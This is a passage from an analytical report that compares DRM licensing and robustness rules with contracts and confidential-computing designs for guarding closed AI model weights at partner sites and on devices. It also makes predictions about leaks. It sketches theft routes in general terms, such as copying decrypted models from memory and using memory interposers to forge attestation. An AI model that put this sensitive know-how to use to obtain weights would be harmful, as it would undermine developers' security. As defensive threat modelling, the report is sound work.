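The guide suggests design and code reviews for ten of these entries, and penetration tests for three of those ten. For the other 41, the test procedures column contains only "Etc." A chip maker could fill in those 41 thoroughly or carelessly, and a television manufacturer reading the checklist might not be able to tell which.

One checklist entry requires decrypted audio and video to stay inside the TEE, yet DReaMcatcher copied decrypted audio on a PC with SL3000. Another entry, on protecting content in transit, mentions only video. Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)* states that the licences and the official rules take precedence over its documentation, such as the checklist.

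According to Android Police, Google's published requirements for Widevine L1 focus more on how secrets reach the device. Controlling that step protects the root key before sale, but it does not prevent programming mistakes like the one Zhao found in the TEE of an L1 phone.

Streaming services can still treat Widevine and PlayReady security levels as interchangeable. *Security Services Platform Documentation*, from the DRM supplier NAGRA, describes an automatic conversion for some browser requests, from the highest Widevine setting to PlayReady's SL3000 and from the next highest to SL2000. The conversion depends only on the level a service requests, so it isn't evidence that two products went through equally strict reviews.

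### What happens after a break

If a manufacturer learns that a new attack has made its product inadequate, AACS LA gives it up to 18 months to stop distributing the product. The rule does not require the manufacturer to recall players already sold.

AACS LA may revoke a key if it has leaked, if someone has copied it into another device, or if a demonstrated flaw makes a leak imminent. It can't revoke a key merely because the manufacturer broke the contract. It can revoke a key without consulting the manufacturer if a court, the US National Security Agency or another competent authority orders it to.

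Keys that many copies of a product share expire automatically about 17 months after delivery. If one leaks earlier, AACS LA waits 60 days before releasing the new media key block and can add up to 90 more at the manufacturer's request. New discs that use the block can't go on sale for another 30 days. The delay can therefore reach

60 + 90 + 30 = 180 days

on top of the notice period and any arbitration. Customers need time to install new keys, but attackers can use the leaked key on new releases during that time.

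AACS LA also has to identify a leaked key before revoking it. Before the first AACS discs went on sale, ISE (2005) warned that revocation fails if an attacker can prevent the owner from tracing the compromised player, and judged that the AACS tracing scheme did not rule this out. SlySoft later made tracing difficult by keeping its methods secret.

A serious breach of the robustness rules costs a manufacturer a fixed $8 million, and a serious breach of confidentiality costs $1 million. A series of related events counts as one breach. But the manufacturer usually has 30 days to correct the problem first, and it can keep the contract from being terminated just by no longer shipping the product. This apparently also avoids the $8 million, because the fixed damages apply only to breaches the manufacturer has not corrected or has no right to correct. It would still owe AACS LA the actual cost of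 revoking and replacing keys.

Studios that helped found AACS or earn at least $5 million a year from content it protects can sue manufacturers directly. They can ask a court to stop sales or award the fixed damages. But after paying its lawyers, a studio must give the rest of the damages to AACS LA for the benefit of all licensees. A studio that loses $100 million because of a weak player can't recover the loss under this contract, though it keeps any separate claim under copyright law.

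The fines may not be large enough to change a manufacturer's behaviour. Suppose better protection costs $2 for each of five million players, or $10 million. If a manufacturer that skips it has a 20% chance of being fined $8 million, its expected fine is only $1.6 million. The risk of revocation is a stronger incentive, because customers will complain if their players can't play new discs.

### How well the rules worked

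The robustness rules gave the studios leverage. After the AACS leaks of 2007, revocation forced the makers of two PC players to improve their protection. The rules also set a minimum standard for companies that would lose little from a leak. The IEEE 1735 standard had no comparable licence, and several chip design tools that used it left their private keys almost unprotected.

The rules did not keep every weak product off the market. One poorly protected DVD player was enough to make DeCSS possible, and enforcement was slow in the Canal+ case. The large number of products makes close supervision difficult, especially because the licensing bodies can't choose only the manufacturers they trust most. DTLA offers licences on a nondiscriminatory basis, according to its *DTCP2* page.

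Rights to inspect products are weak as well. Under the AACS licence, AACS LA or a studio must have good reason to suspect a breach before it can request an inspection by an independent expert. The manufacturer must provide the executable program and design diagrams, but not the source code, and only one inspection is allowed for each implementation. DTCP's terms are weaker still, because the manufacturer may refuse an inspection and nobody may treat the refusal as a sign of guilt (Law Insider, *Common use of Inspection and Report Clause in Contracts*).

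Nobody knows how many weak products the rules prevented, because a manufacturer that fixes a flaw before release has no reason to announce it. The public record probably understates the rules' benefit, but it suggests that they worked better when a licensing body could revoke a product's keys than when it relied on the manufacturer's assurances.

### A draft contract for a model partner

A model developer can ask for more than a DRM licensing body because it has fewer partners and can turn any of them down. The following draft adapts the media clauses, with illustrative time limits:

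| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Use | The partner runs the model only for agreed purposes, does not train other models on its answers, and accepts a limit on the number of answers. |
| Hardware | The partner runs the weights only on machines in the developer's register, with software whose measurement the developer has approved. |
| Keys | The developer runs the key broker. Each permission covers one machine for 24 hours, after which the approved software erases the weights unless the broker renews it. |
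| Physical access | Nobody opens a registered machine alone. One of the people present represents the developer. |
| Inspection | The developer may inspect any site on 24 hours' notice, as often as it wants, and may open and test the machines. |
| Incidents | The partner reports a suspected theft or intrusion within 24 hours and preserves the evidence. |
| New attacks | The developer may stop releasing keys as soon as a new attack affects approved hardware. |
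| Recall | On request, the partner deletes all copies and backups within 72 hours, and an inspector checks this. |
| Damages | The partner places a deposit with a third party, which pays the developer if an arbitrator finds a breach. |

The use clause can limit distillation but not prevent it. The other clauses protect the weights themselves.

The hardware clause needs a register because an attacker can forge remote attestation, as TEE.fail showed. Inspectors can use the register to check which machines should be in the building, and the broker can use it to reject unlisted machines. CI Plus (2026), which covers pay-TV equipment, similarly requires manufacturers to register devices under a specific version of its specification.

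The developer should also replace the "typical consumer" with a realistic opponent. Speith and colleagues needed up to two weeks to extract private keys from a well-protected chip design tool. A team testing a partner's server should therefore have at least several weeks, an administrator account and equipment for tapping the memory. A shorter test would give little evidence of whether the server can resist an attacker who has it for a year.

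Some DRM contracts let the customer keep important keys. Adobe's terms for on-premise software (Adobe, 2015) required customers to follow its compliance and robustness rules and additional security provisions when handling DRM private keys. A model developer that runs its own key broker relies less on the partner's care and can stop releasing keys without going to court, although weights already decrypted stay in memory until the machine erases them.

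The rule on physical access addresses interposers, and it should also cover deliveries of memory modules. As a precedent, the AACS licence requires a company that ships components containing keys to check that the components reach the right customer and report any that go missing, so that AACS LA can revoke their keys.

The contract should penalize partners less for incidents they report quickly than for incidents they hide. If every report led to the maximum penalty, a partner might keep quiet and hope that nobody noticed. AACS LA waives its $1 million confidentiality penalty if the manufacturer reports the breach in time and the breach has caused no serious harm to security. A model developer could similarly reduce the damages for prompt reports.

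The 18 months that AACS allows after a new attack would be far too long for weights. If the commercial loss from a theft halves every four months, as in the earlier example, the share that fades during this period is

1 − 2^(−18/4) ≈ 96%

Nearly all the commercial value the contract was meant to protect would be gone before the deadline. The developer therefore needs the right to stop releasing keys immediately, even though this interrupts the partner's service. A partner that has done nothing wrong will reasonably ask for compensation or a backup service.

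A recall can remove copies that an honest partner knows about. Since deletion is hard to prove, the developer should also put a different watermark in each partner's copy.

The deposit has to reflect both the value of the weights and the chance of proving a breach. If a dishonest partner could gain G and the developer has a probability p of proving it, the penalty F deters the partner only if

p × F > G

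If a partner would gain €40 million by breaking the contract and the developer has a 50% chance of proving it, the penalty must exceed €80 million to deter the partner. A small company can't pay that much, so the developer may have to require insurance or refuse to send it the weights.

### What a 2026 contract can build on

RAND's report on securing model weights pairs its five grades of attacker with five security levels. A site that meets a level should be able to stop attackers of the corresponding grade.

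| Level | Attackers the site should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

These levels suit a partner contract better than classes of tools do, because they account for an attacker's staff, time and money. They also give the developer and the partner a common target. If the developer meets level 4 and the partner only level 2, a thief can go after the partner's copy of the weights, which has only level 2 protection.

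A contract that requires "level 4" also has to say who will assess the partner and what happens if the partner fails, because RAND makes recommendations but does not certify sites. A site that relies on the Intel or AMD servers defeated with interposers falls short of level 4, even if its guards and procedures are excellent.

The confidential inference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers much of the draft's clauses on hardware and keys, but it does not replace terms on inspection, reporting or damages. Developers could combine it with RAND's levels in a shared checklist, so that a partner hosting several companies' models would not need to pass a different review for each. They should still require an outside assessor, because letting partners fill in the checklist themselves would repeat the main weakness of SL3000.

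Governments have tools that private companies lack, such as prosecuting thieves and vetting people for sensitive work. But the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation is only a warning and doesn't set up a certification scheme for partner sites. A contract could also follow the AACS precedent and require the developer to stop releasing keys when a competent authority orders it.

### Whom a contract cannot bind

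A hostile state has not signed the contract and will not pay damages. It may also be able to order a partner in its territory to hand over equipment, whatever the partner promised the developer. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing where it sends weights, but a state can still recruit staff or break into sites abroad.

A partner's employee is not a party to the contract either. The employer may owe damages for a theft, but this will hardly deter someone who expects a large payment and plans to disappear. The contract can limit how many people have the opportunity. AACS LA requires manufacturers to name the employees who receive its most sensitive keys, and a model developer could require the same for administrators. Suppose each administrator independently has a 0.5% chance per year of trying to steal the weights. With 20 administrators, the chance of at least one attempt is

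1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

With four, it falls to about 2%.

Bankruptcy weakens a contract because the partner may no longer have money for damages or staff to guard the machines. AACS LA can end its contract when a manufacturer files for bankruptcy, and the manufacturer must then return or destroy its confidential keys within 30 days. But some countries' insolvency laws restrict clauses that end a contract for this reason, and a court-appointed administrator may want to sell the servers quickly. The developer's deposit should therefore be protected from the partner's other creditors. The key broker should also stop renewing permissions once the partner can no longer staff the site, so that the approved software erases the weights before anyone sells the machines.

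## What the record predicts for partner sites and edge devices

By December 2026, several developers were running unpublished weights on machines they did not control, from a cloud provider's servers to a customer's phone. The risk of a leak differs greatly between these machines.

### Where closed weights run

Developers have usually protected their models by offering them only through cloud services, according to Nvidia, but many business customers want to process sensitive data on machines they control.

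OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs on the machines of a cloud partner, Amazon, which made it generally available in September through Bedrock, its service for hosting AI models (Amazon, 2026). For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock, Amazon claims "zero operator access at the chip", which should keep its own staff from seeing what the chip processes. Another cloud company, CoreWeave, acknowledged in October that cloud customers have typically had to trust a provider that may hold privileged access to the servers. It intends to add similar protection through confidential computing, starting with selected machines.

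Since 2 December, customers have also been able to run Claude inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) explains that the customer supplies space and electricity, while AWS installs and manages the chips, network, storage and software. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses that the customer does not download the model. The same service, AWS AI Factories, is also getting OpenAI's models, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

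Amazon says Nitro v7, a new version of its security hardware, gives operators no access to the chips. Infobae cites a TechCrunch report that this was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Amazon also says Nitro v7 meets Anthropic's security requirements, according to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026). As Clubic describes it, Nitro v7 is meant to keep AWS staff and model developers away from the customer's data, which is a separate task from keeping the customer away from the developer's weights.

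Google lets the customer buy the server. Google Cloud's *How it works* describes the procedure:

1. The customer buys and installs a Dell server in an exact configuration that Google has certified, with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.
2. The customer gives Google the machine's identification numbers.
3. A Google technician visits the site and installs the software.
4. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, a kind of TEE. The server proves their state to Google through Intel's SGX attestation service, over a constant internet connection.
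5. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

This release supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. But Nvidia reported in May 2026 that the newer Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers at customers' sites, and that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, would follow. Smaller developers also let customers host their models. Fortanix, which sells key-release software, quotes an engineer at the voice company ElevenLabs as saying that customers in government, healthcare and finance can run its models on their own servers.

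Google also offers Gemini on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. In 2025 Google Cloud said the US government had authorised its air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret missions. Early users of Gemini on customers' premises include three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media. The cloud company Cirrascale sells Gemini in connected and air-gapped form. An air-gapped server can't send Google regular proof of its state, so Google can't shut it down remotely when something looks wrong.

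Phones and PCs receive smaller models, often with less protection. Google shipped SafetyCore's model as a readable file, and researchers found readable weights in about a third of the Apple model files they examined. Models that run in a browser have the same problem as those in apps, because they also have to run on the user's machine.

These arrangements divide control of the machine differently:

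| Arrangement | Who supplies the machine | Who manages its software | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | AWS | AWS | AWS and the customer |
| Gemini on a connected server | The customer | Google | The customer |
| A model on a phone | The owner | The owner, within limits set by the manufacturer | The owner |

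### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved users, and someone put them online.

The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way in early 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on the forum 4chan and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In most early tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

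Approved users and early customers needed weights they could run, so any one of them could leak the weights by passing on a copy. Mensch did not mention anyone breaking encryption.

The leaked copy of Miqu was quantised and carried a watermark. The case shows that a watermark may fail to deter an employee. We can't tell from it how well a watermark identifies the source of a leak, because Mensch did not say whether this one had led Mistral to the customer. Quantisation limited the loss only slightly, since the compressed model still did well in tests. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users asked for the full-precision version, and one guessed that the person who posted Miqu didn't have it.

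Two cases can't establish how often closed weights leak, because nobody knows how many outsiders hold them, and a thief who keeps a copy secret leaves no public record. Both models were also held by people who could copy them, which attested servers are supposed to prevent.

### The argument that shipped weights will leak

The pessimistic reading of the DRM record can be written as an argument with three premises:

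1. The machine must hold a usable form of the weights.
2. The machine's owner can eventually observe or copy that form.
3. One copy is enough.

Therefore shipped weights will leak.

**The machine must hold usable weights.** This is true of every product described above, because computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for large models. A developer could avoid it by keeping a few of the model's layers on its own server. But the data would then have to travel to the developer and back for every token. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens takes an extra

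500 × 0.05 = 25 seconds

The customer would also send out intermediate results calculated from its private data, which on-premises customers want to avoid. An air-gapped site couldn't use this method.

**The machine's owner can eventually copy the model weights.** The record strongly supports this for devices that rely on software encryption, because researchers have repeatedly copied decrypted models and keys from ordinary memory.

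Attested servers are a harder case because their designers started from the same worry. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* assumes that a model's owner can't trust the host's administrator not to steal the model. Nvidia's design, like the one by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, releases keys only after attestation. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what this should prevent and what it leaves open:

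| Nvidia claims protection against | Nvidia excludes |
|---|---|
| An administrator reading the protected machine's memory | Physical attack |
| A thief copying readable weights from the disk | Side channels, such as timing that reveals a secret |
| Extraction of keys from a virtual machine's usual secret stores | Flaws in the software that runs the model |
| Standard debugging tools | A compromised administrator of attestation or key release |

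Nvidia's claims exclude physical access, which a partner has when it keeps the server in its own building. The claims therefore contradict the premise only for an owner who sticks to normal administrative tools, not for one who is willing to tamper with the hardware.

The interposer attacks showed that such tampering can be cheap. Chuang and colleagues forged Intel attestations after tapping DDR5 memory, and Google's certified server uses DDR5 memory and Intel's SGX attestation. Their method might not work against Google's service, which may include other checks, but the customer has the server to itself before Google's technician arrives. The identification numbers could help Google reject an unknown machine, but they would not reveal a device hidden inside a registered one.

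The best objection to the premise is that physical access alone may not be enough, since Chuang and colleagues also needed control of the operating system. In AWS AI Factories, the customer controls the room but AWS manages the software, so a dishonest customer would also need an AWS administrator's help or a separate flaw to exploit. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Nvidia's "confidential bare metal", which similarly lets a developer run and verify a dedicated machine at someone else's site. Nvidia says that protected models reach up to 98% of normal speed, so lost speed is no longer a strong reason to leave them unprotected. Nitro v7 may also resist attacks that worked on Intel and AMD servers, but Amazon only introduced it in December 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to test it.

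The premise also needs a deadline in place of "eventually". If a protection holds for ten years, a critic can still say it will fail in the eleventh, and no observation could prove the critic wrong. One or two years is reasonable for commercial harm, but dangerous uses may need a longer deadline. AACS would have failed a two-year test, and the Xbox One would have passed it easily.

Once a single copy of a model's weights is published, they are no longer secret anywhere, but the harm depends on which model leaks and who obtains it. Hobbyists could run Miqu, whereas a model with a trillion parameters needs several accelerators and is mainly useful to companies and states. Developers can also keep their most valuable models away from risky sites. Google's certified server gets a light model, and the availability of Claude Fable in customers' data centres varies by region, according to DonanımHaber's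 *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026). The regional limits may have other reasons, but they reduce the number of sites that hold Claude Fable's weights.

**The missing step.** Even if all three premises are true, they show only that somebody could take the weights. The conclusion also requires that somebody tries, and succeeds while the weights still matter. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of a successful theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

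1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Over two years this gives:

| Yearly risk per site | 20 sites | 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 98% |

A leak could be unlikely or almost certain, depending on the number of sites and the chance that any one of them leaks the weights. Nobody has measured that chance for attested sites, and published breaks aren't enough to estimate it because failed attempts rarely become public. The sites also aren't independent, because one new attack could raise the risk at every site that uses the same kind of server.

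The argument therefore works well for popular models on phones, where millions of owners have a copy and some will try to extract it. For partner sites, it shows that a leak is a real risk, but not that it is inevitable.

### Predictions for four cases

The predictions below are inferences from the record and do not appear in any of the sources. The confidence figures are rough judgements. The first two predictions assume the model is valuable enough for skilled people to attack.

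| Case | Likely attacker | Cheapest route | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software encryption on a consumer device | A skilled owner or a competitor | Copying the decrypted model from memory | A skilled attacker extracts the model within a few weeks of starting | 90% |
| TEE on a consumer device | A research team or an organised group | A programming mistake on the least secure supported device | Someone extracts the model within three years of release | 65% |
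| Contracted partner with attested servers | An employee or an outside intruder | A compromised key-release administrator or a flaw in the model software | Fewer than one site in ten loses the weights within two years | 70% |
| Partner under state pressure | A state agency | Forcing the partner to open the machine and help | The agency obtains the weights within a year of deciding to | 80% |

#### Software encryption on consumer devices

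The time scale comes from the studies of Android apps and chip design tools, in which successful extractions took no more than about two weeks. Custom encryption and an unusual file format could make extraction take months, which is the main reason the confidence is not higher.

The prediction would be wrong if several experienced teams with full control of the device each spent months on a widely installed model and reported that they could not recover the weights. A lack of leaked copies would not refute it, because a competitor that recovered the weights would probably keep them to itself.

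#### TEE-protected consumer devices

Few phones can run a large model entirely inside a TEE today. The prediction applies to devices that protect the whole model, including future ones. If a developer leaves some layers outside the TEE, the attack is likely to be easier.

A developer that wants to reach many customers has to support TEEs from several chip makers, and an attacker needs to break only one of them. A programming mistake like the one Zhao found would be enough. Attackers could keep exploiting it on old phones unless the developer stopped sending models to those phones, and many streaming services were unwilling to cut off old phones.

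The Xbox One is the main evidence against this prediction. A phone maker that controls its hardware and software as tightly as Microsoft did, and refuses to send new models to old devices, could protect a model for much longer than three years. The prediction would fail if a model on TEEs from at least three chip makers stayed secret for three years while the developer offered a large public reward for extracting it. Without the reward, nobody could tell whether the TEEs were strong or attackers had ignored them.

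#### A contracted partner with attested servers

The partner company has a contract, a reputation and possibly a deposit to lose, so an individual employee is more likely to steal the weights than the company is. The Miqu leak fits this pattern, although that employee apparently wanted to share the model, not sell it. Attestation should stop such casual leaks because the employee would have no readable file to copy.

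A thief who plans ahead would probably look for a way around the TEE before trying to tap the server's memory. Nvidia's exclusions include two possible routes, the person who administers key release and the software that runs the model. If the developer has a poorly protected backup of the weights, the thief may not need the partner's machine at all, however strong its hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to the time when the model is running, and they give insecure backups as an example of a risk outside its scope.

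Air-gapped sites deserve less confidence than connected ones. The developer can't monitor them remotely, so each site needs its own key broker and frequent inspections. Insiders are the greater concern at these sites because the air gap makes it harder for an intruder to reach the machines over a network.

Confirmed thefts at more than one site in ten within two years would refute the prediction, but a single theft would not. To test this, developers would have to publish how many sites hold their weights and report every theft they discover. Confidence in the prediction is only 70% because attested partner sites are new and secret thefts may already have happened.

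#### A partner under state pressure

Companies want models on their own premises partly because of rules on where data must stay. The Turkish bank Akbank is interested in AWS AI Factories, and its executive vice president said, according to Infobae, that local rules require banks to keep systems and data in the country. Such a rule also puts the server and its weights within reach of local authorities. The Brazilian oil producer Petrobras, which is also interested, is state-controlled, according to Clubic. A developer has to consider what a future government could order, even though neither fact suggests that the company or its government plans to steal weights.

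A state agency can obtain everything the interposer attacks required. It can order the partner to hand over the machine and its administrator passwords and to keep quiet about it. The agency can leave the internet connection running during the attack, so Google's 30-minute limit would not necessarily stop it. The attack would take longer in an arrangement like AWS AI Factories, because the agency would also need to pressure AWS staff or find a flaw in AWS's software. Confidence in this prediction would fall considerably if a design that resists physical tampering replaced today's Intel and AMD memory encryption.

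The 80% applies only if an agency decides to take the weights and has the partner's full cooperation. It is not the probability that a state will try. An independent team could test the prediction by attacking the type of server that partners use, with physical access, administrator rights and a year to work. If several such teams got neither the weights nor a way to forge attestation, the prediction would be wrong. Years without a public leak would be only weak evidence against it, because an agency that succeeded would have good reason to hide it.
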